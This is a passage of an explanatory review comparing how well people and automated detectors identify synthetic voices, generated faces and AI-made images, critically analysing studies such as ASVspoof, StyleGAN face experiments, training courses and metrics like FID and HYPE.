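Developers of speech systems have traditionally asked listeners to rate naturalness, and the average rating is called a mean opinion score (MOS). In voice conversion challenges, which are competitions between systems that change one voice into another, listeners rate naturalness from 1 ("completely unnatural") to 5 ("completely natural"), as *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) describes. They rate likeness to the target speaker on a separate scale, from "same, absolutely sure" to "different, absolutely sure".

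A high naturalness score does not show that a voice is hard to detect. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) points out that listeners in rating tests usually know the speech is synthetic. They are rating its quality, not judging whether a person produced it, and a listener can find a clip very natural and still think it is fake.

Averages can also hide differences. Suppose listeners give every synthetic clip a 4, but give half of the human recordings a 3 and the other half a 5. Both sets have a mean opinion score of 4, yet anyone who knew the pattern could tell from a clip's rating alone whether it was synthetic.

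Scores from different tests are not comparable, since listeners rate a clip partly against the others they hear in the same test. King criticises the developers of VALL-E 2 for basing a claim of "human parity" on scores that other researchers had collected in many separate tests. Scores also depend on who is listening. In the 2019 Blizzard Challenge, an annual comparison of text-to-speech systems, speech experts rated one system as natural as recorded speech, but other groups of listeners did not. King, who has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007, reports a growing consensus that standard methods such as mean opinion scores are no longer fit for purpose.

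### Fakes that fool only people or only detectors

The best-known tests of speech detectors are the ASVspoof challenges, which began in 2015. Teams compete to build detectors that protect speaker verification systems, which check a person's identity by voice. The organisers call each method of producing fake speech an attack. The 2019 test of synthetic and converted speech had 13 attacks, numbered A07 to A19, and 11 of them did not appear in the training data.

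Wang and colleagues ran two baseline detectors on these attacks and also tested 1,145 people. The listeners imagined that they worked in a bank's call centre and rated clips from 1 (certainly a machine) to 10 (certainly a human). Four of the attacks show how the results could differ:

| Attack | EER, first baseline | EER, second baseline | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 15.2% | 19.0% | could barely tell it from real speech |
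| A11 | 0.1% | 0.1% | detected it much more easily than A10 |
| A13 | 26.2% | 9.6% | detected it easily |
| A17 | 19.6% | 7.7% | detected it easily |

A13 and A17 were therefore hard for the detectors but easy for people. Both produce sound by filtering an existing waveform, a technique that the training attacks did not use. In A17 the original waveform is a recording of a person, so the result may keep fine details of human speech even though it sounds wrong to a listener. A10 and A11 differ only in their waveform generator, but that difference was enough to make one easy and the other difficult for both people and detectors.

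A17 could evade a detector, but it did not impersonate its target speakers well. The organisers' speaker verification system had an EER of 3.9 per cent on A17, close to its 2.5 per cent on ordinary human impostors. Its EER on A10 was 58 per cent, which means it tended to score the fakes as a better match for the target speaker than real recordings of that speaker.

Listeners also compared each clip with a recording of the target speaker, and their ratings for A10 did not differ significantly from those for the real person. But their instructions were to treat any artificial voice as a different speaker, so this test, unlike Barrington and colleagues', mixed judgments of identity with judgments of realness.

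Wang and colleagues do not name any attack that fooled people but not the baseline detectors. However, A10, which people could barely detect, may have fooled them but not the best of the 48 entries in the challenge. A second paper, *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021), reports that this entry combined seven classifiers and had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.22 per cent. At that rate it missed about 140 of the 63,882 fake clips. Even if all of those came from A10, it caught at least 97 per cent of the A10 clips.

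That detector may have succeeded without analysing the speech. Müller and colleagues explain that in the ASVspoof 2019 data, the length of the silence at the start and end of a clip often indicated whether it was real or fake. They built an online game in which 472 people each judged at least ten clips and then saw the right answer and a detector's verdict. A detector that could use the silence was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people. Another detector, tested on clips with the silence removed, did about as well as people, with an average gap of 10 percentage points per attack. On the attack labelled A10, both people and this second detector were right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time.

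This second detector also did poorly on A07, which people found easier. Müller and colleagues suggest that A07's waveform generator may have learned to remove the traces that detectors use, because it was trained against a program built to recognise its output. It can't have removed all of them, because the first of Wang and colleagues' baselines had an EER of zero on A07.

More recent tests have also found that people and detectors make different mistakes. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people recognised real recordings more often than several detectors did. The human listeners also caught some low-quality or robotic clips that the detectors missed.

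### Noise, compression and unfamiliar generators

Distribution shift is a serious problem for speech detectors too. According to King, detectors in the first ASVspoof challenge, in 2015, were almost perfect on familiar attacks but very poor on one new text-to-speech system.

Mai and colleagues measured a similar drop on the clips their listeners heard. Detectors trained on the same speakers and generator had an AUC of 1.00, while detectors trained on other datasets had an AUC of 0.25, which means they usually scored real clips as more likely to be fake than the fake ones. The listeners' AUC was 0.74, or 0.76 for those who had heard examples. Averaging the listeners' scores for each clip raised the AUC to about 0.95, so a crowd without training came close to the detectors trained on the same speakers and generator.

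The 2019 ASVspoof challenge shows that a good score on clean data can be misleading. One part covered replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of the real speaker to the verification system. The organisers simulated most of these attacks by computer, but also hid some recordings made in real rooms, with background noise. Nautsch and colleagues report that the five best combined systems had equal error rates below 1 per cent on the simulated attacks and between 20 and 34 per cent on the real ones. A simple baseline beat all five on the real attacks, with a rate of 12.7 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent on the simulated ones. Replayed speech is not synthetic, but the result suggests that the leading systems had learned details of the simulation.

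In the 2021 challenge, the organisers passed recordings through telephone lines or compressed them, as MP3 encoding does. King reports that every deepfake detector generalised poorly to methods of producing speech that were absent from its training data, and that almost all relied on artefacts in the parts of the recording without speech. This reliance resembles the problem with silence in the 2019 data, and helps to explain why results from clean recordings do not carry over to transmitted or compressed ones.

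Noise alone can seriously hinder detection. In a 2022 challenge with Mandarin speech, organisers mixed high-quality fakes with background noise and music, and the best detectors had equal error rates above 20 per cent. On recordings in which only part of the speech was fake, the best rates were below 5 per cent. Adding music may therefore hide a fake better than inserting it into a mostly real recording.

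### Current voices and doubts about real ones

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated the online game with newer voices. This time 1,768 people gave 35,532 verdicts on English recordings, and the fakes came from 138 systems. The table compares the two games. The d′ and c figures follow from the accuracy figures, and a negative c is a lean towards "machine":

| | 2021 game | 2026 game |
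|---|---|---|
| Fakes identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real recordings identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Listeners' d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Listeners' c | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Detector's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have begun to distrust real speech but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The figures only partly support this. If listeners had kept the same sensitivity and become suspicious enough to reject 36 per cent of real recordings, they would have caught about 80 per cent of the fakes. They caught 71 per cent, so they had also become less able to tell real recordings from fakes.

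The real recordings had also changed. In 2021 they came from people reading in a specially quiet room, while the 2026 set included In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings from the internet. Lavan and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that better fakes in the same test can make listeners doubt real voices. The experiment therefore does not show that people have become more suspicious of recordings they hear in daily life.

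Although overall accuracy on fakes was stable, it varied widely between systems. People identified 61 per cent of clips from commercial services and 66 per cent from systems that generate speech token by token, as VALL-E does. They identified 75 per cent from an older family of text-to-speech systems and 86 per cent from the attacks in a recent ASVspoof challenge. The game used clips from the systems people found difficult more often, so people would have scored higher on an even mixture.

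The detector's lead is less certain than it looks. Müller and Choong trained it partly on private data, and the public part of its training data may have included speech from some of the systems in the game. The 95.5 per cent figure for 2021 probably comes from the detector that could use silence. Even so, the 2026 detector was at least 84 per cent accurate on every family of systems, including the commercial voices that people found hardest.

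Players improved a little with feedback, from 67 per cent in their first five rounds to 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15. Some of this may be because better listeners kept playing. In Mai and colleagues' experiment, where nobody received feedback, people did not improve.

Müller and Choong suggest sending recordings to human reviewers when the detector's result is uncertain. This would work best for clips like those from A13 and A17, which were hard for detectors but not for people. It may help less with current voices. The detector was least accurate, at 84 per cent, on systems that generate speech token by token, and people recognised only 66 per cent of those systems' clips.

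## Generated faces: people err in a consistent direction

People have judged some generated faces to be more human than photographs of real faces. They misread the differences between the two, so their accuracy falls below 50 per cent. Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' experiments could barely tell cloned voices from recordings of real speakers, but they did not find the clones more human.

### Generated faces that look more human than photographs

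The first faces to have this effect came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of competing programs. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, describe how it learns:

1. The first program, the generator, starts with random pixels and produces an image.
2. The second program, the discriminator, compares the image with photographs of real faces. If it can tell the difference, it sends that information back.
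3. The generator adjusts its image and tries again, until the discriminator can no longer tell its faces from real ones.

Nightingale and Farid used 400 faces generated by the GAN StyleGAN2 and 400 photographs of real people, matched for age, ethnicity, gender and general appearance. The 315 judges saw one face at a time and correctly identified it as real or generated 48.2 per cent of the time. Other participants rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones.

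An accuracy of 48.2 per cent looks like guessing, but Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found a different pattern when they separated the same data by the ethnicity of the faces. They then showed the White faces to 124 new judges, all White Americans, who each saw 50 generated faces and 50 real ones. The accuracy figures below follow from the other two columns:

| Faces and judges | Generated faces judged human | Real faces judged human | Accuracy |
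|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White faces, original judges | 50.5% | 51.3% | 50% |
| White faces, original judges | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41% |
| White faces, new judges | 65.9% | 51.1% | 43% |

White faces made up a quarter of the original set, so the poor result on them lowered overall accuracy by just two points. A bias towards answering "human" cannot explain accuracy below chance. The new judges' average d′ of −0.49 confirms that they judged generated faces to be human more often than real ones. The three faces they most often called human were all generated.

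### Why a typical face looks real

Psychologists often describe faces as points in a "face-space", with the average face at the centre, where real faces are most common, and distinctive faces further out. Miller and colleagues argue that a GAN exaggerates whatever is most common in its training photographs, so its faces cluster even more closely around the average. About 69 per cent of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, which would make its White faces especially typical. This explanation for the effect of ethnicity is still a hypothesis. Miller and colleagues suggest testing it by training a GAN on equal numbers of faces from each group.

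To find out what had misled the judges, they asked another 610 people to rate the White faces. Each person rated one of 14 qualities, without knowing that any of the faces were generated. The researchers then compared the ratings with the faces' true sources and with the earlier judges' verdicts:

| Quality | Really more typical of | Judges took it as a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Good proportions | generated faces | a human |
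| Familiarity | generated faces | a human |
| Being easy to remember | real faces | a generated face |
| Attractiveness | generated faces | a generated face |
| Symmetry | generated faces | a generated face |
| Distinctiveness | real faces | neither |
| Expressiveness | real faces | neither |

Easily remembered faces were in fact more likely to be real, so the judges used the first three qualities in the wrong direction. Good proportions misled them most. They made no significant use of averageness itself (the opposite of distinctiveness), but relied on impressions that tend to accompany it.

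A classifier trained on the 14 average ratings identified 94 per cent of the faces correctly. It had no access to the images, so it used only what people could see. A single judge could not easily have matched it, because each face's ratings came from about 300 people and the classifier learned from labelled faces.

Judges who made more mistakes on generated faces also tended to be more confident. Miller and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate their ability. But on real faces, the more confident judges made fewer mistakes. Both results would follow if more confident judges answered "human" more often.

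A second measure, which adjusts for a judge's general level of confidence, showed that 59 per cent of the judges had misplaced confidence in their answers. Misreading could also produce this result, because someone who takes good proportions as a sign of a human will be most certain about the best-proportioned faces, many of which are generated.

### Super-recognisers

Some people, known as super-recognisers, are exceptionally good at recognising faces. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 of them with 89 other people. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the super-recognisers correctly classified 57.3 per cent of 200 White faces, half of them generated, while the others correctly classified 50.7 per cent. The researchers had removed images with obvious flaws.

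The comparison group was highly motivated and had above-average face recognition skills. Dunn and colleagues also report that super-recognisers scored 15 points higher than a typical sample, which puts that sample's accuracy at about 42 per cent, close to that of Miller and colleagues' judges.

The researchers used neural networks trained to recognise faces to measure how far each face was from the average. The generated faces were closer to the average than the real ones. Super-recognisers tended to label the most average faces as generated, though perhaps not consciously. The comparison group relied more on age and often assumed that older-looking faces were real.

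Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy, but combining those of eight people from the comparison group did not. Simple probability predicts this. If eight people are each right 57.3 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority verdict is right about 66 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. A group whose members are right 51 per cent of the time gains almost nothing. If they are each right only 43 per cent of the time, as Miller and colleagues' judges were, the majority verdict is right only about a third of the time.

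The super-recognisers' advantage was small, and some people in the comparison group did better than some super-recognisers (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*). Dunn suspects there may be a separate group of people who are especially good at spotting generated faces, whether or not they are good at recognising real ones.

### Training people to look for flaws

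Nightingale and Farid also trained 219 people to look for common flaws in generated images and told them after each face whether they had been right. The trained judges were right 59.0 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for the untrained judges.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tried a course that took only about five minutes. It pointed out flaws in six faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave people ten practice faces with feedback. The test faces came from StyleGAN3, a newer version of the same program. Separate groups took the test with and without the course. In the table, a positive c is a lean towards "real":

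| Group | Generated faces caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Training helped both groups, but it only raised the ordinary participants from below chance to chance, so they still could not tell generated faces from real ones. By a rough calculation from sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), about half of the increase in generated faces detected came from a weaker tendency to answer "real", and the rest came from better discrimination.

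In a second experiment, participants saw a generated face beside a real one, so a tendency to answer "real" could not affect the score. Untrained ordinary participants picked out the generated face 42 per cent of the time, and trained ones 48 per cent. Super-recognisers scored 54 per cent without training and 64 per cent with it.

Some of the improvement may have come from looking more carefully, because trained participants took nearly twice as long over each face as untrained ones in the single-face test. The course also depends on the faces having visible flaws, and someone choosing a picture for a fake profile can generate many faces and discard the flawed ones.

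### Training people to use overall impressions

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, directed people's attention to overall impressions instead. In their first study, 45 people rated about 100 faces on distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness, according to the researchers' account on the website Childmags. The training did not explicitly tell people how to use these qualities to identify generated faces.

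BBC News Brasil's *Can you identify an AI-generated face?* (2026) reports that average accuracy rose from around 40 per cent to 80 per cent. The Australian National University's statement *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* reports that all the participants improved and the best became almost perfect.

The participants learned to do this by eye, so the information must already have been visible to them. Reversing their original verdicts would have raised their accuracy only from 40 to 60 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, they must also have used differences they had previously overlooked, or used the familiar ones more consistently. Any overlooked differences probably included distinctiveness and expressiveness, since the judges in Miller and colleagues' study had ignored both.

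ANU says that the training works on StyleGAN faces. It is not yet known whether it works on faces from other generators or how long its effect lasts. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that a different short course was still effective after 20 days. That is encouraging for training in general, but people may retain one course better than another.

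### Faces from other generators

Training on StyleGAN faces may not transfer to newer image generators. Many of these use diffusion, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people 20 real faces and 20 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. The judges were right 65.5 per cent of the time. They called 74 per cent of the real faces real, but only 43 per cent of the generated ones, so there was no hyperrealism.

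The judges also rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the reverse of the pattern with StyleGAN2. Someone who had learned to treat typical faces as generated might therefore do worse on these images. Judges who relied more on smooth skin as a sign of a generated face were more accurate. Miller and colleagues' judges had also used this cue, but it had not significantly improved their accuracy.

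Ivory and colleagues' experiment differed from Miller and colleagues' in other ways. The faces and judges came from several ethnic groups, and the judges saw labelled examples before they began. The experiment also used only 20 generated faces. The results therefore cannot show that the change of generator removed the effect.

People also do worse than chance on faces from some newer generators that are not GANs. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people recognised only 20 per cent of images made with ChatGPT as synthetic, and 62 per cent of real photographs as real. That corresponds to a d′ of roughly −0.5, about the same as for White StyleGAN2 faces.

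People who are good at judging faces may not be good at judging voices. Ivory and colleagues also gave their participants voice clones and recordings from Lavan and colleagues' study. Accuracy on the voices averaged 54 per cent, and a person's d′ for faces explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in their d′ for voices. Participants were more confident, on average, when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference was much smaller for voices than for faces. On a measure of how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, they scored above chance for faces and slightly below chance for voices.

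### People and detectors on the same faces and videos

Detectors have done far better than people on StyleGAN2 faces. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, ran two detectors on faces that 2,203 students at the University of Florida also judged. One was a neural network trained to recognise generated images, and the other looked for unusual patterns in the images' frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness changes across a picture. In a second experiment, two other detectors and 1,901 students judged 70 ten-second videos, half of which were deepfakes:

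| Material | Judge or detector | Fakes caught | Real items right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces | Neural network | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Still faces | Frequency detector | – | – | 79% |
| Still faces | Students | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Videos | FaceForensics | 83% | 14% | 49% |
| Videos | Recurrent neural network | – | – | 39% |
| Videos | Students | 50% | 75% | 63% |

The students called 69 per cent of the generated still faces real, compared with 67 per cent of the photographs. Their ratings gave an average AUC of 0.53, slightly better than guessing. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues link these poor results to hyperrealism, but the figures mostly show a tendency to answer "real" for both kinds of face. The faces were of mixed ethnicity, so mistakes about the White ones may have had less effect on the average.

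The reversal on videos is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it seems. The researchers chose video detectors that had not been trained on the dataset the videos came from, to test existing detectors on unfamiliar material. The image detectors, by contrast, were known to work well on GAN faces. FaceForensics labelled 86 per cent of the real videos as fake, so its score of 83 per cent on the deepfakes does not show that it could distinguish them from real videos. With only 70 videos, the other detector's 39 per cent is compatible with guessing.

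Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, suggests in a statement from the University of Florida (2026) that people did better on videos because videos contain more cues. Movement may well help, but the two experiments also used different kinds of fake. The still faces were entirely generated, and the researchers removed those with visible flaws. The deepfake videos were recordings of real people that programs had altered, for example by swapping the face. Some of the videos may have been easier to spot for that reason.

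People compare less favourably with a detector trained on similar videos. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021) compared people with the winning program from a deepfake detection competition. When 882 people saw a real video and a deepfake side by side, 82 per cent outperformed the program, according to Input's *Are humans better than AI at detecting deepfakes*. On single videos, people and the program had similar accuracy. Combining their verdicts gave the best results, but people who saw the program's verdict often changed their answers for the worse.

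Detectors for still faces also have trouble with unfamiliar material. Miller and colleagues mention a popular browser extension for detecting fake profile pictures that works only on StyleGAN faces. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* explains that automated detectors often look for visible flaws or for differences in facial symmetry or image frequencies. A new generator may not leave the same traces.

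Ordinary changes such as compressing or shrinking an image could also remove some of this evidence. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and shrinking blends neighbouring pixels. Both affect the high frequencies that some detectors use, but have much less effect on a face's proportions or expression. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues took their real faces from a set of high-quality images, 1,024 pixels wide, and do not report results for compressed or shrunken copies. Their best detector's 97 per cent may therefore not hold for a small profile picture that a website has compressed.

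## Photographs and scenes: falling human accuracy and unreliable realism scores

Most pictures online show more than a face. A photograph of a street or a family meal has more details for a generator to get right and more places for a judge to look for mistakes. People used to be fairly good at finding those mistakes. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Das, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that US adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for models released since 2025.

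Das calls 54 per cent close to chance. If that is the share of generated images that people identified correctly, they could barely tell generated images from real photographs if they also called half of the photographs AI-generated. If they mislabelled only a quarter of the photographs, their d′ would be nearly 0.8. The size of the fall in accuracy also depends on how the images from old and new models were chosen.

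### Two large tests from 2024

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed one week of an online quiz that Microsoft ran in August 2024. About 12,500 people gave 287,000 verdicts on a mixture of real photographs and images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion and other generators, and 62 per cent of the verdicts were correct.

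The researchers describe this as only slightly better than flipping a coin. A player who always answered "AI" would have scored 68 per cent, because that share of the images shown was generated. But the players could tell the images apart to some extent. They recognised 63 per cent of the generated images and, by subtraction, about 59 per cent of the real ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6.

People did better in an experiment by Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, which collected 749,828 observations from 50,444 visitors to a public website. In the main phase, visitors judged 149 real photographs and 450 images of people generated by Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They correctly identified 76 per cent of the generated images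 and 74 per cent of the real ones. These averages exclude 72 images, 68 of them generated, that more than 90 per cent of judges got right. Including them would raise the figure for generated images to about 79 per cent.

Both tests took place in 2024 and used some of the same generators, yet their results differ by about 13 percentage points. In the University of Waterloo's *Can you tell AI-generated people from real ones?*, 260 participants misjudged nearly 40 per cent of pictures of people, half of which came from Stable Diffusion or DALL-E. Differences between studies can therefore be almost as large as the fall that Das reports, so comparing results from separate studies would be a poor way to measure a trend.

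### What makes an image hard to judge

Microsoft's players did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Roca and colleagues suggest that people's skill at recognising faces helps them notice abnormalities. That can't be the whole explanation, because the players were right less than half the time on faces made by GANs. Pictures of people may also be easier to judge because errors such as a sixth finger are obvious, whereas almost any shape is plausible for a hill.

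The players also scored below 50 per cent on inpainted images, in which a program had replaced one object in a real photograph. Most of the image is real, so a judge who doesn't look at the replaced object will find nothing wrong.

The three images that players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6 per cent recognised a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan as real. It has unusual light and colours, and a fast shutter made a helicopter's blades look frozen. Roca and colleagues think people have come to associate AI with a polished, dramatic style. Someone who judges images by that style will doubt a striking photograph and accept a generated image that looks like an amateur snapshot.

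Kamali and colleagues sorted their images by the complexity of the scene:

| Scene | Generated images identified | Real photographs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full figure | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

They conclude that accuracy rises with scene complexity, because a crowded scene gives a generator more chances to make a mistake. The table only partly supports this, since candid groups were the most complex scenes but people identified generated ones barely more often than generated portraits. Leaving out the easiest images may have hidden some of the effect, because the generators' most obvious failures tended to be in scenes other than portraits.

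When the researchers randomly varied the viewing time, accuracy on generated images rose from 72 per cent after one second to 77 per cent after five and 82 per cent after twenty. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72 to 77 per cent in the first five seconds, then levelled off. Viewers who look for longer can find a mistake that shows an image is generated, but they rarely find anything that proves a photograph is real.

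The extra time helped people most with objects that could not work as drawn. Accuracy on images with such faults rose by 18 points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for faults in anatomy or style. Only 54 per cent of verdicts were correct on one such image, which showed a tennis player holding a lopsided racket with slack strings. About 61 per cent of people's comments concerned anatomy and 21 per cent concerned objects, even though the researchers found faulty objects in 59 per cent of the difficult images and faulty anatomy in 51 per cent.

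Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) reports that people could distinguish real from fake in about five out of six images. This figure appears to be the share of generated images that people identified more often than chance when they had enough time, rather than an accuracy of 83 per cent.

### Choosing the best images

These tests often use a generator's most realistic images. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look generated at first glance. Selection like this can make a generator's output seem much more realistic than it typically is.

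Suppose people recognise most of a generator's images as generated 90 per cent of the time, but one in ten is so convincing that they catch it only half the time. They will catch 86 per cent of a random sample. If someone makes ten images and publishes the most convincing one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is this hard to catch, and people will catch the published image 64 per cent of the time on average. With thirty images from the same generator to choose from, the figure falls to 52 per cent.

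To measure the effect, Kamali and colleagues used the prompts behind 39 of their selected images to generate 482 unfiltered ones. The selected images were harder to identify than 84 per cent of the unfiltered ones. The average difference in accuracy was 31 percentage points for selected images that people had identified 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and 4 points for those identified more than 80 per cent of the time. Part of the 31-point difference reflects luck rather than the researchers' judgement, because an image entered that group only if it had turned out to be unusually convincing.

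Selection can also distort comparisons between generators. People recognised 76 per cent of the selected portraits from Midjourney as generated, 74 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion and 73 per cent of those from Firefly, which makes Firefly look slightly more realistic than the others. But across all scenes, selection lowered accuracy by 19 points for Firefly and only 8 for Midjourney, so a random sample might well have reversed the order of those two.

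In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) used captions of real photographs as prompts for Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. His 165 participants were right 54 per cent of the time. Pavão argues that his test resembles what people see online, because those who share generated pictures also choose the best ones.

That is a good reason to use selected images to test whether one careful forger can fool people, but selected images are a poor guide to pictures that a program produces in bulk and posts unchecked. Kamali and colleagues see human selection as a bottleneck for anyone who wants to flood the internet with convincing fakes. But a program could do some of the selecting, as Jakesch and colleagues' programs did with written profiles.

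### Detectors on familiar images and images in circulation

Roca and colleagues say that a detector they are developing is right more than 95 per cent of the time on both real and generated images, and is about equally accurate on every kind of scene. They do not describe the test images in their text, so it is unclear whether the detector was trained on images from the generators used in the test.

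Detectors trained on GAN images tend to miss images from diffusion models. Editing can also defeat them. Kamali and colleagues describe a comparison of four detection methods in which cropping and compression, both common on social media, reduced accuracy almost to chance. Another detector's accuracy fell only from 90 to 85 per cent after similar changes.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, mostly on social media or through a free checking service. All of them contained realistic faces. Three openly available detectors did far worse on these images than on the ones their developers had used:

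| Detector | AUC on original test images | AUC on circulating images |
|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Detectors of fake video and audio showed similar falls. At its usual threshold, UFD flagged almost every image, real or fake, while NPR caught only 29 per cent of the fakes. Users often submitted images because they could not tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder to judge than a random sample of pictures online.

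The best commercial detector was right 82 per cent of the time and had an AUC of 0.90. Its main weakness was missing fakes, of which it caught 71 per cent. Of the images it flagged, 99 per cent were fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) counts 1,191 fake and 759 real images in the collection, which implies that the detector wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of the real ones.

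Further training on part of the collection raised the open detectors' best accuracy to only 69 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for always answering "fake". Chandra and colleagues blame the small number of training images. But *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* reports that a reworked version of UFD's simple method reached 81 per cent, almost as good as the best commercial product. The open detectors' poor results therefore don't show that the images lacked usable evidence.

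*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the same gap in its review of several benchmarks, or standard test collections. On Chameleon, a set of images chosen because they deceive people, the accuracy of leading detectors falls towards chance. In a benchmark by the company Sumsub, simple changes to image quality defeat most openly available detectors. The paper also presents a new detector, so the researchers have an interest in stressing the weaknesses of older ones, but their account agrees with the results of Chandra and colleagues.

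Chameleon also shows that images that fool people are not necessarily easy for detectors to identify, as GPT-2's top-k text was. Choosing images by eye may leave their statistical traces intact, but a detector may not have learned to recognise those traces.

The GenImage benchmark contains millions of images from eight generators, but later analysis found that its real and generated images also differed in compression and resolution. A detector could therefore get a misleadingly high score by recognising how a file had been saved, much as speech detectors exploited the silence in the ASVspoof recordings.

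Chandra and colleagues conclude that even commercial detectors do not match trained forensic analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90 per cent or more. They did not test any analysts. Their estimate comes from the seven people who labelled the collection, three experienced and four research interns. The team's leader checked 269 of the image labels and disagreed with 9 per cent. Every disagreement was about whether an image should count as "unknown", not whether it was "real" or "fake".

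Two analysts can agree on a label and both be wrong. The labellers also had more evidence than the detectors, because they traced images to their original sources, ran reverse image searches and read fact-checkers' reports. This evidence could settle cases that the image alone might have left open. Their accuracy from the image alone is unknown.

### Scoring a whole generator

Developers who want to know whether a new generator is better than an old one need a score for the generator as a whole. Since about 2017, the usual choice has been the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A lower score is better. The calculation has three steps:

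1. A neural network called Inception-V3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, known as features. Researchers trained this network to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.
2. For each set, typically 50,000 images, a program calculates the average of every feature (the mean, μ) and how the features vary together (the covariance matrix, Σ). These two quantities define a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve.
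3. The program computes the distance between the Gaussian for the real images (R) and the one for the generated images (G):

FID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the averages are. The second compares the spreads, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_R − μ_G)² + (σ_R − σ_G)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 in real images. A generator with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 4. A generator with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 also scores 4, though its images are all typical but too similar to each other. A single score therefore cannot show whether a generator's images are unrealistic or lack variety.

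Scoring a set of images is a different task from classifying a single image. Suppose that 10 per cent of real photographs and 20 per cent of a generator's images show dogs, and that the generated images are otherwise perfect. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, so nobody can classify single images with more than 55 per cent accuracy. But in sets of 50,000 images, the difference between 5,000 dogs and 10,000 is unmistakable. Conversely, if every generated image contains a faint pattern that doesn't affect Inception-V3's features, the FID can be close to zero even though a detector for that pattern is always right.

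### Testing the scores against people

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring realism directly, by how well people can tell generated images from real ones. In the simpler version, 30 people each judge 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the share they get wrong. In the other version, each image appears for 0.1 to 1 second. The time shortens when people answer correctly and lengthens when they don't, until it settles near the shortest exposure at which they can still tell the difference.

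The judges first had to classify at least 65 per cent of both real and generated images correctly in a qualifying test. The table shows their results for four GANs trained on small pictures of celebrities' faces, 64 pixels wide:

| Generator | People's error rate | Exposure needed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 50.7% | 439 ms | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | 40.3% | 364 ms | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | 10.0% | about 100 ms | 67.7 |
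| WGAN-GP | 3.8% | about 100 ms | 43.6 |

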